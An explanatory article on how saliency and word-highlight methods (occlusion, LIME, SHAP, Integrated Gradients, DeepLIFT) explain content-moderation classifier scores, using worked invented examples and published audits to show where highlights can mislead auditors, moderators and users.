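# Saliency maps and word highlights for explaining content moderation classifiers, and how far an audit can rely on them

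## How a moderation classifier decides, and what a highlight claims to show

A moderation classifier is a model that gives a post or an image a score for breaking a rule, such as a platform's rule on hate speech. Social networks, newspapers with comment sections and other sites that publish users' writing run these classifiers over far more material than people could read. The score comes without a reason, so developers and researchers compute a highlight, a display that marks the words or image regions said to have driven the score. On an image, the highlight is usually a coloured overlay, or heat map. The procedures that produce highlights are called saliency methods. People use highlights to repair classifiers, to check flags, to argue that a classifier is biased and to tell users why their posts were removed. All of these uses assume that the marked words or regions influenced the score.

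The word "saliency" comes from the study of vision. A saliency map originally predicted where in a picture a person's eyes would land first, and researchers checked such maps against eye-tracking recordings. Machine-learning researchers later borrowed the name and the look of the map for maps meant to show how much each pixel influences a model's output, and others did the same for words. There is no comparable instrument for checking these newer maps, so much of the research on highlights looks for other ways to check them.

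How moderation classifiers decide matters more as platforms automate more of their moderation. In 2020, the digital-rights group EFF urged platforms to keep their pandemic-era automation temporary. In July 2026, it wrote that this automation had become the norm. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, from March 2026, sets out a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" on Facebook and Instagram. Much of the published evidence concerns Perspective API, a free scoring service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, which handled 500 million requests a day in 2021. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) counts 241 papers that use or study the service. Jigsaw will switch it off on 31 December 2026.

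### From a post to a penalty

In African American English, a dialect common among Black Americans, the post "I saw his ass yesterday" means "I saw him yesterday" and is not an insult. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) uses this pair of sentences in its study of how classifiers treat the dialect.

The software first splits the post into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. An image is already a grid of numbers, its pixels. Anything outside this input cannot affect the score. Perspective, for instance, receives only a short text, without the sender, the addressee or any earlier conversation. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (Sabadin, Harding and Kingston, 2026) gives the example of a message telling a 13-year-old, "don't tell your mum about our chats". The sender might be an adult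 stranger, or an older sibling hiding a surprise present. A classifier that receives only the text must give the message the same score in both cases, and no highlight can show which of them sent it.

Next the network condenses the tokens into one long list of numbers, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the results to get a total, *z*. In a common design, the score is then 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)), which always falls between 0 and 1. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, tested a public classifier of this type, toxic-bert, which produces a separate score for each of six labels, including threat, insult and identity attack.

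Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday" a toxicity score of 0.95 and "I saw him yesterday" a score of 0.06. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a collection with equal numbers of toxic and harmless comments, a balance that real comment sections do not have. Hartmann and colleagues therefore object to reading a score of 0.95 as a 95% chance that the post is toxic.

A person then has to choose the threshold, the score at or above which the system flags content. Ghimire reports that the sentence "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scored 0.68 on toxic-bert, and the same sentence with "Muslim" in place of "Christian" scored 0.90. At a threshold of 0.70, the system flags only the second sentence. At 0.60 it would flag both, and at 0.95 neither. The bias is in the scores, but whether anyone loses a post because of it depends on the threshold. A highlight can help explain only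 the scores. It might mark "Muslim" as a reason for the 0.90, but it can't show why someone set the threshold at 0.70.

A classifier can flag permitted content, which is a false positive, or miss rule-breaking content, which is a false negative. In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) measured both errors for five commercial services, including Perspective, on datasets widely used in this field. Civil Comments contains fairly long comments written by people, each labelled by several annotators. HateXplain contains short posts labelled for hate and for the group under attack, and its annotators also marked the words they based their labels on. ToxiGen uses machine-written statements about social groups to cover implicit hate, which is expressed without slurs.

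Perspective's error rates varied widely across datasets. On Civil Comments it flagged 3.3% of the harmless texts and missed 20.9% of the hateful ones. On HateXplain it missed about the same share of hateful posts but flagged 42.3% of the harmless ones. On ToxiGen it flagged only 1.2% of the harmless texts but missed 75.4% of the hateful ones. Yet even on ToxiGen, it scored a randomly chosen hateful text above a randomly chosen harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught many more hateful texts, so a fair part of those misses probably came from the threshold rather than the model.

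Choosing what to do with a flagged post is a separate decision. According to Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022), one model predicts whether a post is hate speech, and another system chooses whether to delete the post, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. Sites that buy their scores from a service have to build this step themselves. The 2025 audit by Hartmann and colleagues describes the usual arrangements: a moderator sees every score and decides, a moderator sees only the cases close to the threshold, or the site deletes everything above the threshold without human review. Jigsaw advised its customers against full automation. On Facebook, a removal can also add a strike to the author's account, and restrictions get longer as strikes accumulate. Meta also acts on posts that match, or nearly match, something already found to break the rules. These removals need not start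 from a classifier's prediction, so a highlight can explain little about them.

### What the marks stand for

Most highlights are post-hoc explanations, which are computed after training without changing the model. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, defines the most common kind as a list of numbers (*a*₁, …, *a*ₙ), one for each token, where *a*ᵢ is the estimated importance of token *i* to the model's prediction. These numbers are called attribution scores, and the display colours the words with the highest scores. Different methods can give different scores for the same post and model.

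An attribution score also depends on a comparison. The contribution of "ass" to the 0.95 is measured relative to a version of the post without it, and someone has to choose that version. This neutral version is called the baseline input, and it might be text with its words masked or a plain grey image. If the baseline is "I saw him yesterday", the gap to divide among the words is 0.95 − 0.06 = 0.89. If the baseline is the whole post masked, the gap will probably be different, because a classifier returns some score even for a blank. The attribution scores will then change too, even though the post and the model are the same.

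Giving each word one number also assumes that words contribute separately. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this the linearity assumption, without endorsing it. It suits hate speech badly. HateCheck, a suite of test sentences for hate speech classifiers, contains both "That's only natural for a queer like you" and "We fought hard for queer rights". If "queer" is highlighted in both, the highlights look the same, though only the first sentence is an attack. Sabadin and colleagues report that the four classifiers in the original HateCheck study got only about 18 to 40% of the harmless reclaimed slurs right. For classifiers like those, a highlight on the slur may well be accurate, but someone who sees it in the first sentence can't tell from it that the second would be flagged too. Sun also describes highlights that score pairs of tokens or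 of longer phrases, which can at least represent combinations.

The methods available for computing these numbers depend on how much access someone has to the model. Some methods change the input and measure how the score changes. Others need the model's weights or its gradients, which measure how fast the score would change with a tiny change in each input number. Outsiders rarely have either, and usually have only query access, which means they can send inputs and read scores. None of the five services in the 2025 audit offered more than that. Perspective also accepted only one query a second, which matters because a single highlight can take many queries.

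### Looking right and being right

Jacovi and Goldberg distinguish two properties of explanations that people often confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning behind the model's prediction, and plausibility is how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other.

Suppose a classifier has learned to give high scores to African American English in general, based on its spellings and turns of phrase. It flags a post in that dialect that contains a slur, and the highlight falls on the slur, though the classifier would have flagged the post without it. The highlight is plausible, because almost any moderator would accept the slur as the reason, but it is unfaithful, and it hides the dialect bias that an audit should find.

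This worry is plausible. Sap and colleagues trained a classifier on a widely used set of about 25,000 labelled tweets. It labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, against 9.0% of those in what they call White-aligned English. (They used another model to infer each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary, so the groups are approximate.) Their data do not show which features of the tweets caused the difference. For example, Perspective gave a toxicity score of 0.90 to a greeting in the dialect that included a reclaimed slur, and 0.07 to "What's up, bro!", but the greetings differ in both the slur and the spelling, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

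Harris, Halevy and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, tried to separate the effects of word choice and grammar. They replaced the swear words in roughly 6,000 tweets in the dialect with milder words of similar meaning. The share that their classifiers labelled hateful, abusive or offensive fell by roughly 20 to 30%. The four categories of dialect grammar they examined seemed to make little difference. Bose, Pandey and Fund, in *[Re] Exploring the Role of Grammar and Word Choice in Bias*, broadly confirmed the result for swear words, though its size depended on how they chose the replacements. So for these classifiers, a highlight on the swear word would often be at least partly faithful. Finding that out took an experiment on the input, because an unfaithful highlight would look the same.

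Even a highlight that faithfully reflects the classifier's decision can mislead, because readers may interpret it differently. Many readers see "ass" as a swear word, but Harris and colleagues explain that it is also part of an ordinary construction for emphasis in African American English. If a highlight marks the word in "I saw his ass yesterday", one reader may conclude that the classifier caught bad language, and another that it penalised a dialect.

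Jacovi and Goldberg think people cannot judge which highlights are faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Researchers often compare a highlight with the words that human annotators marked. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) treats this comparison as a measure of plausibility. The comparison cannot also measure faithfulness, because when a classifier flags a harmless post for a silly reason, a faithful highlight should mark the words behind that decision, even if they look silly to a person.

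Checking whether people work better with the highlights doesn't establish that the highlights show what the model used. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is correct and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted commas, and their decisions would improve, even though every highlight would be a false account of what the model used.

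Faithfulness can still be tested. A highlight is a claim about which parts of the input mattered, so one can delete the marked words and see whether the score falls. Jacovi and Goldberg also warn against demanding perfection, because any explanation simplifies the model and will disagree with it on some input. They prefer to ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input, which is a more useful question for anyone examining a particular classifier.

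### Four readers of a highlight

How much faithfulness matters depends on who is using the highlight. A developer wants to know whether the classifier relies on something it should not, such as an identity term (a word like "gay" or "Muslim" that names a social group). An unfaithful highlight leads the developer to fix the wrong thing, but the developer has access to the model and can run further tests.

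A moderator instead has to decide whether a post breaks the rule, and the answer does not depend on the classifier. When a moderator has a long comment and little time, a highlight mainly serves to point out the passage worth reading. It should be judged by what Sun calls utility, which is whether the explanation helps a person do the task. The danger is that a convincing highlight on a false positive makes the moderator more likely to accept the wrong flag.

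An outside auditor asks whether a classifier treats some groups worse than others, and why. Query access is often enough to find out whether it does, but explaining why is much harder. Hartmann and colleagues write that Perspective's disparities can be measured from outside but not explained, because Jigsaw did not document who labelled the training data, what instructions they had or which texts they saw. A faithful highlight would identify the words the model used, but not how it came to use them. The model may also change. When researchers rescored RealToxicityPrompts, a standard collection of text snippets, with a later version of Perspective, the number that counted as toxic fell by 49%. Jigsaw had retrained the model without publishing a changelog, so highlights from before the update could describe a classifier that was no longer running.

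The last reader is the person whose post was removed, who wants to know which rule it broke and how to get it back. EFF asks platforms to let such users appeal and supply context, and to have human moderators decide. A highlight could help with an appeal if it showed that the system had flagged the post because of a harmless word. But this user typically sees only one post and its highlights, and can't see the scores or test the sentence with a word changed.

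## Highlighting words by removing or masking them

The most direct way to find out whether a word affected a classifier's score is to remove the word and score the post again. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) describes 26 explanation methods based on this idea. They differ in how they remove part of the input, which of the model's outputs they track, and how they turn the changes into one number for each part. Occlusion, LIME and SHAP matter most for text, and they can give quite different numbers for the same post.

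Suppose a classifier gives the harmless post "Gay and queer parents welcome" a score of 0.80. Masking either "gay" or "queer" alone lowers the score to 0.70, but masking both lowers it to 0.10. This classifier reacts strongly to identity terms, and one of them is enough to produce a score nearly as high as both together.

### Occlusion

Occlusion masks one word, leaves the rest of the post alone and records the drop in the score. In the notation of *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), the attribution score of a word *w* in a text *x* is

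*a*(*w*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* without *w*)

where *f* is the model's score. For "gay" this is 0.80 − 0.70 = 0.10, and "queer" gets 0.10 too. Together that makes 0.20, although masking both terms lowers the score by 0.70. Each term covers for the other, so removing either one alone changes little. A developer who saw two faint marks on this post might conclude that identity terms barely matter to the classifier, which would be badly wrong.

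Occlusion can also give words too much credit. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, use a toy model that outputs 1 when two features are both present and 0 otherwise. Removing either feature reduces the output to 0, so occlusion credits each with 1, for a total of 2, twice the model's output. A moderation classifier could behave like this when an attack combines a group's name with a hostile verb, each harmless alone.

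A word can also get a negative score, if removing it raises the model's output. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, found such words in film reviews by erasing words and measuring how well a sentiment classifier then predicted the correct label. One review praised "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", and the classifier did better without "bonehead". In moderation, a negative score usually means that the word made the post look more acceptable.

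### LIME

LIME, short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations, removes words in random combinations, because the effect of removing two words need not be the sum of removing each. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced it. For a post, it works like this:

1. Make many copies of the post and delete a random set of words from each.
2. Send every copy to the classifier and record its score.
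3. Give each copy a weight, which is higher the closer the copy is to the original.
4. Fit a linear formula that predicts the scores from which words are present.

The formula is *g*(*z*) = *w*₀ + *w*₁*z*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*z*ₙ, where *z*ᵢ is 1 if word *i* is present and 0 if it is missing. LIME finds the numbers *w* that minimize the weighted sum of squared errors, Σ *π*(*z*) (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))², where *π*(*z*) is the weight of copy *z*. The attribution score of word *i* is *w*ᵢ.

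Mardaoui and Garreau (2020) describe the LIME library's default procedure in *An Analysis of LIME for Text Data*. LIME makes 5,000 copies of a post. For each copy, it picks at random how many distinct words to delete, from one to all of them with equal probability, and then picks the words at random. Deleting a word removes all its occurrences. Their formula gives a copy of a five-word post a weight of 0.91 with one word missing, 0.67 with two missing and 0.09 with four missing.

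Suppose that "and", "parents" and "welcome" have no effect on the invented classifier. With those default weights and enough copies, LIME gives "gay" and "queer" about 0.27 each, but it also gives the other three words about 0.02 each. Removing one identity term lowers the score slightly, and removing the second lowers it steeply. No linear formula can match this pattern, and some of the resulting error appears as weight on the three words that have no effect.

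LIME can still reveal when a classifier relies on irrelevant words. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into "Christianity" and "Atheism" with 94% accuracy. It highlighted words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. They confirmed the problem in the training data, where "Posting" appeared in 22% of the examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

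### SHAP

SHAP divides the score among the words with a formula that Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 for sharing a payoff among the players of a game. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treat the words as the players. The method starts with every word masked, puts the words back one at a time, and measures how much each one adds to the score. A word's share is the average amount it adds across every possible order.

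If the two identity terms are the only features, they can be restored in two orders. Restoring "gay" first raises the score from 0.10 to 0.70, adding 0.60. Restoring it after "queer" raises the score from 0.70 to 0.80, adding 0.10. The average contribution of "gay" is therefore (0.60 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.35, and the average for "queer" is the same.

For *n* features, the Shapley value of feature *i* is

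*φ*ᵢ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

The sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out *i*, and |*S*| is the number of features in *S*. The score when only the features in *S* are unmasked is *v*(*S*), so the right-hand bracket is the change in score when *i* is unmasked too. The left-hand bracket is the share of all possible unmasking orders in which exactly the features in *S* are unmasked before *i*. Occlusion keeps only the term in which the word is unmasked last.

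Shapley values satisfy completeness, which means the attribution scores add up to the model's output minus its output on the baseline input. Here 0.35 + 0.35 = 0.80 − 0.10. Lundberg and Lee call this local accuracy. They proved that among methods that give each feature one number and add the numbers up, only Shapley values combine it with two other reasonable properties: a missing feature gets zero, and a feature's number doesn't fall if the model changes so that the feature contributes more. But the proof takes the masking method as given, as Sarpong and Commey point out, and a different method can produce different Shapley values.

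The formula requires scoring every combination of words, or 2ⁿ versions of the post. Sarpong and Commey put the practical limit at about 20 features. For longer posts, Lundberg and Lee's Kernel SHAP scores a sample of the combinations and fits a linear formula, as LIME does, but with different weights. The full post and the fully masked one get infinite weight, so the linear formula must match both scores exactly. In the example, it must give 0.10 for the fully masked post and 0.80 for the full one, so two terms that behave alike must get 0.35 each.

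The table compares the methods on all five words, still assuming that only the identity terms affect the score.

| Method | Each identity term | Each other word | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.10 | 0 | 6 |
| LIME, default settings | about 0.27 | about 0.02 | 5,000 |
| SHAP, exact | 0.35 | 0 | 32 |

### Which number to use

At a threshold of 0.5, the system flags the post, and it still does if either term is masked alone. Masking both lifts the flag, but this is easy to miss in the attribution scores. Someone who subtracts SHAP's 0.35 for "gay" from 0.80 gets 0.45 and might expect the post not to be flagged without that word, but it would score 0.70. Someone who subtracts both occlusion scores gets 0.60 and might conclude that the identity terms didn't cause the flag, although the post scores 0.10 without them.

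These are mistakes in reading the numbers, and the methods are working as designed. Occlusion suits a person who wants to know what happens if one particular word is removed and nothing else changes. SHAP suits a developer who wants to divide the whole difference in score between this post and a blank one among the post's words. LIME summarises how the score behaves across many copies of the post with words removed, which is a less natural thing to want. A user who wants the post back needs the smallest set of words whose removal changes the decision. For the invented post, that set is both identity terms. Li and colleagues trained a separate model to search for such sets.

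The narrowness of occlusion can be an advantage. In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) tested 16 variants of explanation methods on hate speech classifiers to see which could identify the predictions that change most under an identity swap. Occlusion did best for classifiers built on the language model BERT. This makes sense because a swap, like occluding the identity term, leaves the rest of the post unchanged. For the same reason, both could miss the problem in the invented post, where the score would stay at 0.70 if "gay" were swapped for a word the classifier ignores, because "queer" would remain.

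The scale of the score also matters, because scores are confined between 0 and 1 and the same contribution from a word moves a score of 0.50 much further than one of 0.95. The SHAP library's tutorial *Positive vs. Negative Sentiment Classification* therefore converts scores to log-odds, ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)), before explaining them. For a classifier of the common design described earlier, this recovers the total *z* from which the model computed the score. The invented scores of 0.80, 0.70 and 0.10 become 1.39, 0.85 and −2.20, and each identity term gets 1.79. These numbers add up correctly, but a moderator can't compare 1.79 with a threshold of 0.5.

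### What goes in the gap

The SHAP calculation used 0.10 as the score of the post with both terms masked, but that score depends on what replaces them. If a different filler raised it to 0.30 and left the other scores unchanged, SHAP would give each term (0.40 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.25. Occlusion would still give each term 0.10, because it does not use the score with both terms masked.

In practice, fillers differ in how close to neutral they are. *Uniform Discretized Integrated Gradients* (2024) reports a model's output on inputs made only of filler, which should ideally be close to zero. At 100 tokens, the output was 0.07 for the mask token, which stands in for missing words when language models are trained, and 1.12 for the padding token, which fills up short inputs. The outputs were 0.48 and 0.97 at 10 tokens, and 1.36 and 1.40 at a single token. The mask token therefore looks like the better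 choice, but neither was close to neutral for very short posts.

*Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) also uses the mask token. It notes that every way of masking has some weakness, but argues that the mask token creates no unnatural input. That seems optimistic for moderation, because a classifier trained on ordinary posts has probably never scored one with a mask token in it. Outsiders may not be able to use the token anyway, since a commercial service may well read a typed-in mask token as ordinary characters.

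Deleting words avoids the token but damages the sentence. Without its identity terms the example reads "and parents welcome", and LIME's copies can be much worse. ELI5's *black box text classifiers*, a tutorial for another library that follows the LIME procedure, shows a distorted text with a few scattered words, such as "kidney", "isn" and "tech", among stray commas. The classifier still returns a score for this text, but there is little reason to trust it because the classifier was trained on real sentences.

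Harbecke and Alt (2020), in *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling*, replace the removed word with words that a language model predicts for that position. The resulting sentences are natural, but the method now compares the word with likely alternatives instead of with its absence. If "gay" is removed from "gay and queer parents welcome", the language model could easily fill the gap with "lesbian" or "trans". The classifier's score would then hardly change, and "gay" would look unimportant even if the classifier reacts to every word of this kind.

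Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *LIME-LLM*, report that fluent replacements bring highlights closer to human rationales, the words annotators marked as reasons for their labels. They measured how often each method ranked a marked word above an unmarked one in 50 HateXplain posts that a classifier had correctly labelled hateful or offensive. A random ranking would score 0.5. Standard LIME scored 0.34, a version of SHAP 0.52 and their own method 0.63.

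This result should be read with caution, because agreement with annotators measures plausibility, not faithfulness. The method also prompts a large language model to fill the gaps so that the label stays the same or flips, so the new sentences reflect what that model treats as hateful, which may differ from what the classifier does. If broken text only added noise, LIME's result should drift towards 0.5, not fall to 0.34, so something else in the comparison may have contributed. There is also a practical obstacle, since an earlier method that paraphrases the whole post failed on 86% of the HateXplain posts, probably because safety filters blocked the rewrites.

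Removing parts of an input cannot explain some behaviour, whatever replaces the missing parts. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No patch of the photograph is responsible for the label, so removing patches cannot reveal the reason. This method could also miss a classifier that penalises a dialect because of small cues in almost every word, since each word would receive only a small share of the attribution.

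### Random samples and pieces of words

Because LIME deletes words at random, two runs on the same post can give different highlights. *Green LIME* (2025) notes that fixing the random seed, the number that starts the random draws, makes the result repeatable. But a different seed might have ranked another word highest. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME, their method, fairly robust to sampling noise, but *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) counts the sampling among several sources of uncertainty that users shouldn't overlook.

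Mardaoui and Garreau proved that LIME's scores converge as the number of copies grows. The number their proof requires grows with the ninth power of the number of distinct words, so a post with twice as many distinct words needs 512 times as many copies. This is a worst case, and real runs probably need far fewer. The scores also depend on a setting that controls how fast the weights fall with distance, and using more copies doesn't remove that dependence. In one of their experiments, the word "came" had a negative score when this setting was about 0.1 and a positive one when it was above 0.2. The default is 0.25, and they know of no principled way to choose the setting.

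It is sensible to run the method several times with different seeds and see how much the scores vary. *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations* (2026) calls this spread the noise floor and measures it for both LIME and SHAP, because Kernel SHAP samples too. It uses tables of numbers, but the check works equally well on posts. If "gay" outscores "parents" by less than the spread between runs, the ranking is meaningless. Very short posts avoid this problem because five words have only 32 combinations, so an auditor can score them all.

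A token may also be only part of a word. The LIME library removes whole words, while ferret, a library for comparing explanation methods, runs LIME on the classifier's own tokens. Suppose a classifier splits "homophobic" into "homo" and "phobic". Masking "phobic" leaves "homo", a slur, on its own, so the score may rise. The display could then show "homo" as a reason for the flag and "phobic" as a reason against it. Masking the whole word is easier to interpret but hides how each token affected the score.

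### Explaining a system from outside

All of these methods need only the model's scores, so they work with query access, unlike Integrated Gradients, which needs the model's gradients. Hartmann and colleagues used SHAP in their audit of commercial services.

The number of queries an outsider must send depends on the method. For a post of 20 distinct words, occlusion takes 21 queries, LIME takes 5,000 by default, and exact SHAP takes 2²⁰, or a little over a million. At Perspective's limit of one query a second, that comes to 21 seconds, 83 minutes and 12 days. Some services also charge for queries. At the $0.40 per thousand calls that Hartmann and colleagues list for Microsoft's service, one LIME highlight costs $2, so explaining 10,000 posts would cost $20,000. Auditors can take fewer samples, but this makes the highlights noisier.

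The word scores also depend on what the system returns. If it returned only "flagged" or "not flagged", an outsider would have to treat those results as 1 and 0. Masking either identity term alone in the invented post leaves the flag in place, so occlusion would give both terms exactly zero, while SHAP would still give each 0.5.

Classifiers built on large language models can add noise to the scores because they may answer differently when they receive the same text twice. *llmSHAP* (2025) shows that completeness then fails. Storing the first answer for each masked version and reusing it restores completeness and saves queries. But the stored answers are still only one random draw, so the scores can add up perfectly and still change if the answers are drawn again.

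### What the libraries display

The LIME library colours the words of the post and shows the largest scores beside it in a bar chart. In Mardaoui and Garreau's example, orange words raise the model's output and blue words lower it. LIME limits the number of words it reports to keep the explanation readable, so an uncoloured word may still have had some effect. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2023) used LIME to make the highlights for their study of people acting as moderators, *Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"*.

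In the SHAP library's text plot, red marks words that raise the output and blue marks words that lower it. The plot also shows the base value, which is the output before any word has contributed. When neighbouring tokens have a joint effect that is large compared with their separate effects, SHAP can colour them as a single chunk. In the invented post, it might colour "Gay and queer" as one block, which would be more useful than two separate marks because it would at least suggest that the terms belong together.

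Both libraries pass their charts to general plotting software, which can garble the words. Zia and Malik (2026), in *When Explanations Cannot Be Read*, drew charts for hate speech and offensive-language classifiers in Urdu, Arabic, Persian and Hebrew, and tested whether text-recognition software could read the words. The attribution scores were always correct, but in charts made with default settings the text-recognition software got between 82% and 98% of the characters wrong, because the letters were in the wrong order and, in the three languages that use Arabic script, disconnected. A common workaround made the Urdu charts slightly worse. A mid-2026 version of the plotting software fixed the default charts for Arabic and Persian but broke the workaround in all four languages without showing an error.

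## Highlighting words from the model's gradients and attention

Explaining a score by removing words is slow because every altered copy of the post needs its own run through the classifier. A developer who has the model's weights can get numbers for all the words at once from its gradients or attention weights. Gradients show how the score would respond to small changes in a word, while attention weights show how the network mixed information from different words. Neither directly measures a word's contribution to the score, and the methods below differ in how they try to estimate it.

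### What a gradient measures

A token's embedding is the list of numbers that represents it inside the network. The standard version of BERT uses 768 numbers per token. The gradient with respect to a token's embedding is another list of the same length. Each entry is the rate at which the score would change if the matching number in the embedding rose slightly and everything else stayed fixed. If an entry is 2, raising the matching number by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.02. One backward pass through the network produces these gradients for every token in the post.

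A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in a word's embedding. A word can contribute a lot to the score even when such changes no longer affect the score much. The changes are also artificial, because adding 0.01 to one number in the embedding of "gay" doesn't produce the embedding of "lesbian", a blank or any other word.

Gradient times input comes closer to measuring how much a word contributes to the score. It multiplies each gradient entry by the matching number in the word's embedding and adds up the products. For example, if the embedding were just two numbers, 0.5 and −1, with gradient entries of 0.4 and 0.1, the products would be 0.2 and −0.1, and the word would get a value of 0.1. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) describes this as a first-order approximation of the change in output if the input were set to zero. It assumes that the score would keep changing at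 its present rate until the input reached zero, which is true of a model that only multiplies its inputs by weights and adds them up, but not of a neural network.

### Saturation and Integrated Gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, show how badly this can go wrong with a model that has a single input:

*f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*)

The output rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1, and then stays at 1. This flattening is called saturation. At *x* = 2, a small change in *x* doesn't change the output, so the gradient is 0, and so is gradient times input. Both are 0 even though the change in *x* from 0 to 2 is the only thing that could have raised the output from 0 to 1.

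A post with several slurs could easily saturate a moderation classifier. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017), in *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, give an example of saturation with two inputs, either of which is enough to produce the full output. When both are present, both gradients are zero and removing either input alone leaves the output unchanged, so gradients are no better than occlusion here. This is an extreme form of the problem with "Gay and queer parents welcome".

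Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, avoids the problem by looking at the gradient along a whole path. It starts at a baseline input *x*′, moves in a straight line to the real input *x*, and averages the gradient along the way:

IGᵢ(*x*) = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*F*(*x*′ + *α*(*x* − *x*′)) / ∂*x*ᵢ d*α*

*F* is the model's output, and *α* goes from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real input. In the example above, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second half. Multiplying the average gradient, 0.5, by the distance, 2, gives 1. This equals *f*(2) − *f*(0) because Integrated Gradients satisfies completeness, as SHAP does. In the example with two inputs, each input gets 0.5.

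Software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points usually bring the total within 5% of the correct value, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation model. The number of points doesn't have to grow with the length of the post, so the method needs much less computation than exact SHAP for anything longer than a sentence.

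Choosing the baseline is harder. For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an all-zero embedding. They admit that this is not a valid text, but argue that it works because training tends to give unimportant words small embeddings. They also advise checking that the baseline scores near zero. The points between the baseline and the input are not valid text either, since half the embedding of "queer" does not correspond to a word. Integrated Gradients therefore relies on unnatural inputs, as do the methods that mask words. Nine years later, *A Comparative Explainability Framework for DeBERTa-v3 in Zero-Shot Medical Abstract Classification* (2026) still lists sensitivity to the baseline as an open issue.

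Even with the same baseline, Integrated Gradients and SHAP can disagree. Suppose a model outputs the smaller of two inputs, min(*x*₁, *x*₂). With inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero for both, the output is 1. Integrated Gradients gives all of it to the first input, because only the smaller input affects the output at each point on the path. SHAP gives each input 0.5. The same could happen with an attack that needs both a group's name and a hostile verb, if the classifier's score followed the weaker of the two signals. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the choice between the two answers somewhat subjective. Each method has been proved to be the only one of a certain kind with certain properties, so such proofs don't settle which to prefer.

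### One number per word

For a BERT-sized model, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients produce 768 numbers per word, one for each number in the word's embedding. Each word's highlight is based on a single number, usually the mean of those 768 or their L2 norm (the square root of the sum of their squares).

| Numbers for one word (invented) | Mean | L2 norm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, −0.3, 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.54 |
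| −0.4, 0.3, −0.2 | −0.10 | 0.54 |
| 0.5, −0.5, 0 | 0 | 0.71 |

The mean keeps the sign, so it shows that the first word raised the score and the second lowered it. The L2 norm gives only a size, so the two words look identical, and a word that made a post seem friendlier can be coloured as strongly as a slur. The norm also breaks completeness, whereas the mean only divides the total by the number of entries.

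The mean also has a weakness. Large positive and negative entries can cancel out, as they do for the third word, and then small errors in them decide the sign. Wang and colleagues attribute the poor results of mean-based variants at spotting biased predictions to this need to get the sign right. For a plain gradient, not multiplied by anything, the sign of the mean has little meaning. It shows whether the score would rise or fall if every number in the embedding increased by the same amount, which doesn't correspond to any change someone would make to a post. The L2 norm of a plain gradient does have a clear meaning. It is the fastest rate at which a small change to the word's embedding could move the score.

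*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) cites an earlier evaluation in which none of the common ways of reducing a word's list of gradient values to a single score was consistently better than the others. Anyone who publishes a gradient highlight should therefore state which method they used, because the choice can change which word ranks highest.

The limited range of the score also affects gradients. Other things being equal, gradients are about 25 times smaller at a score of 0.99 than at 0.5. Every word's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the ranking of words within a post stays the same. But if the display uses the same colour scale for every post, the posts that the classifier flags most confidently can get the faintest highlights. Taking the gradient of *z*, the total that the score is computed from, avoids this.

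### Passing the score back through the layers

DeepLIFT, the method of Shrikumar and colleagues, handles saturation with only one backward pass. It runs the network on the real input and on a baseline, then compares each unit's values in the two runs. Its Rescale rule divides the change in a unit's output by the change in its input, instead of using the slope at one point as an ordinary gradient does. DeepLIFT multiplies these ratios together from the score back to the words. In the example with two sufficient inputs, each gets 0.5, as with Integrated Gradients.

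With min(*x*₁, *x*₂), the Rescale rule also gives all the credit to the smaller input. Shrikumar and colleagues consider this misleading because it hides that both inputs matter, and they devised a second rule, RevealCancel, for such cases. Sundararajan and colleagues regard the same result as a matter of taste.

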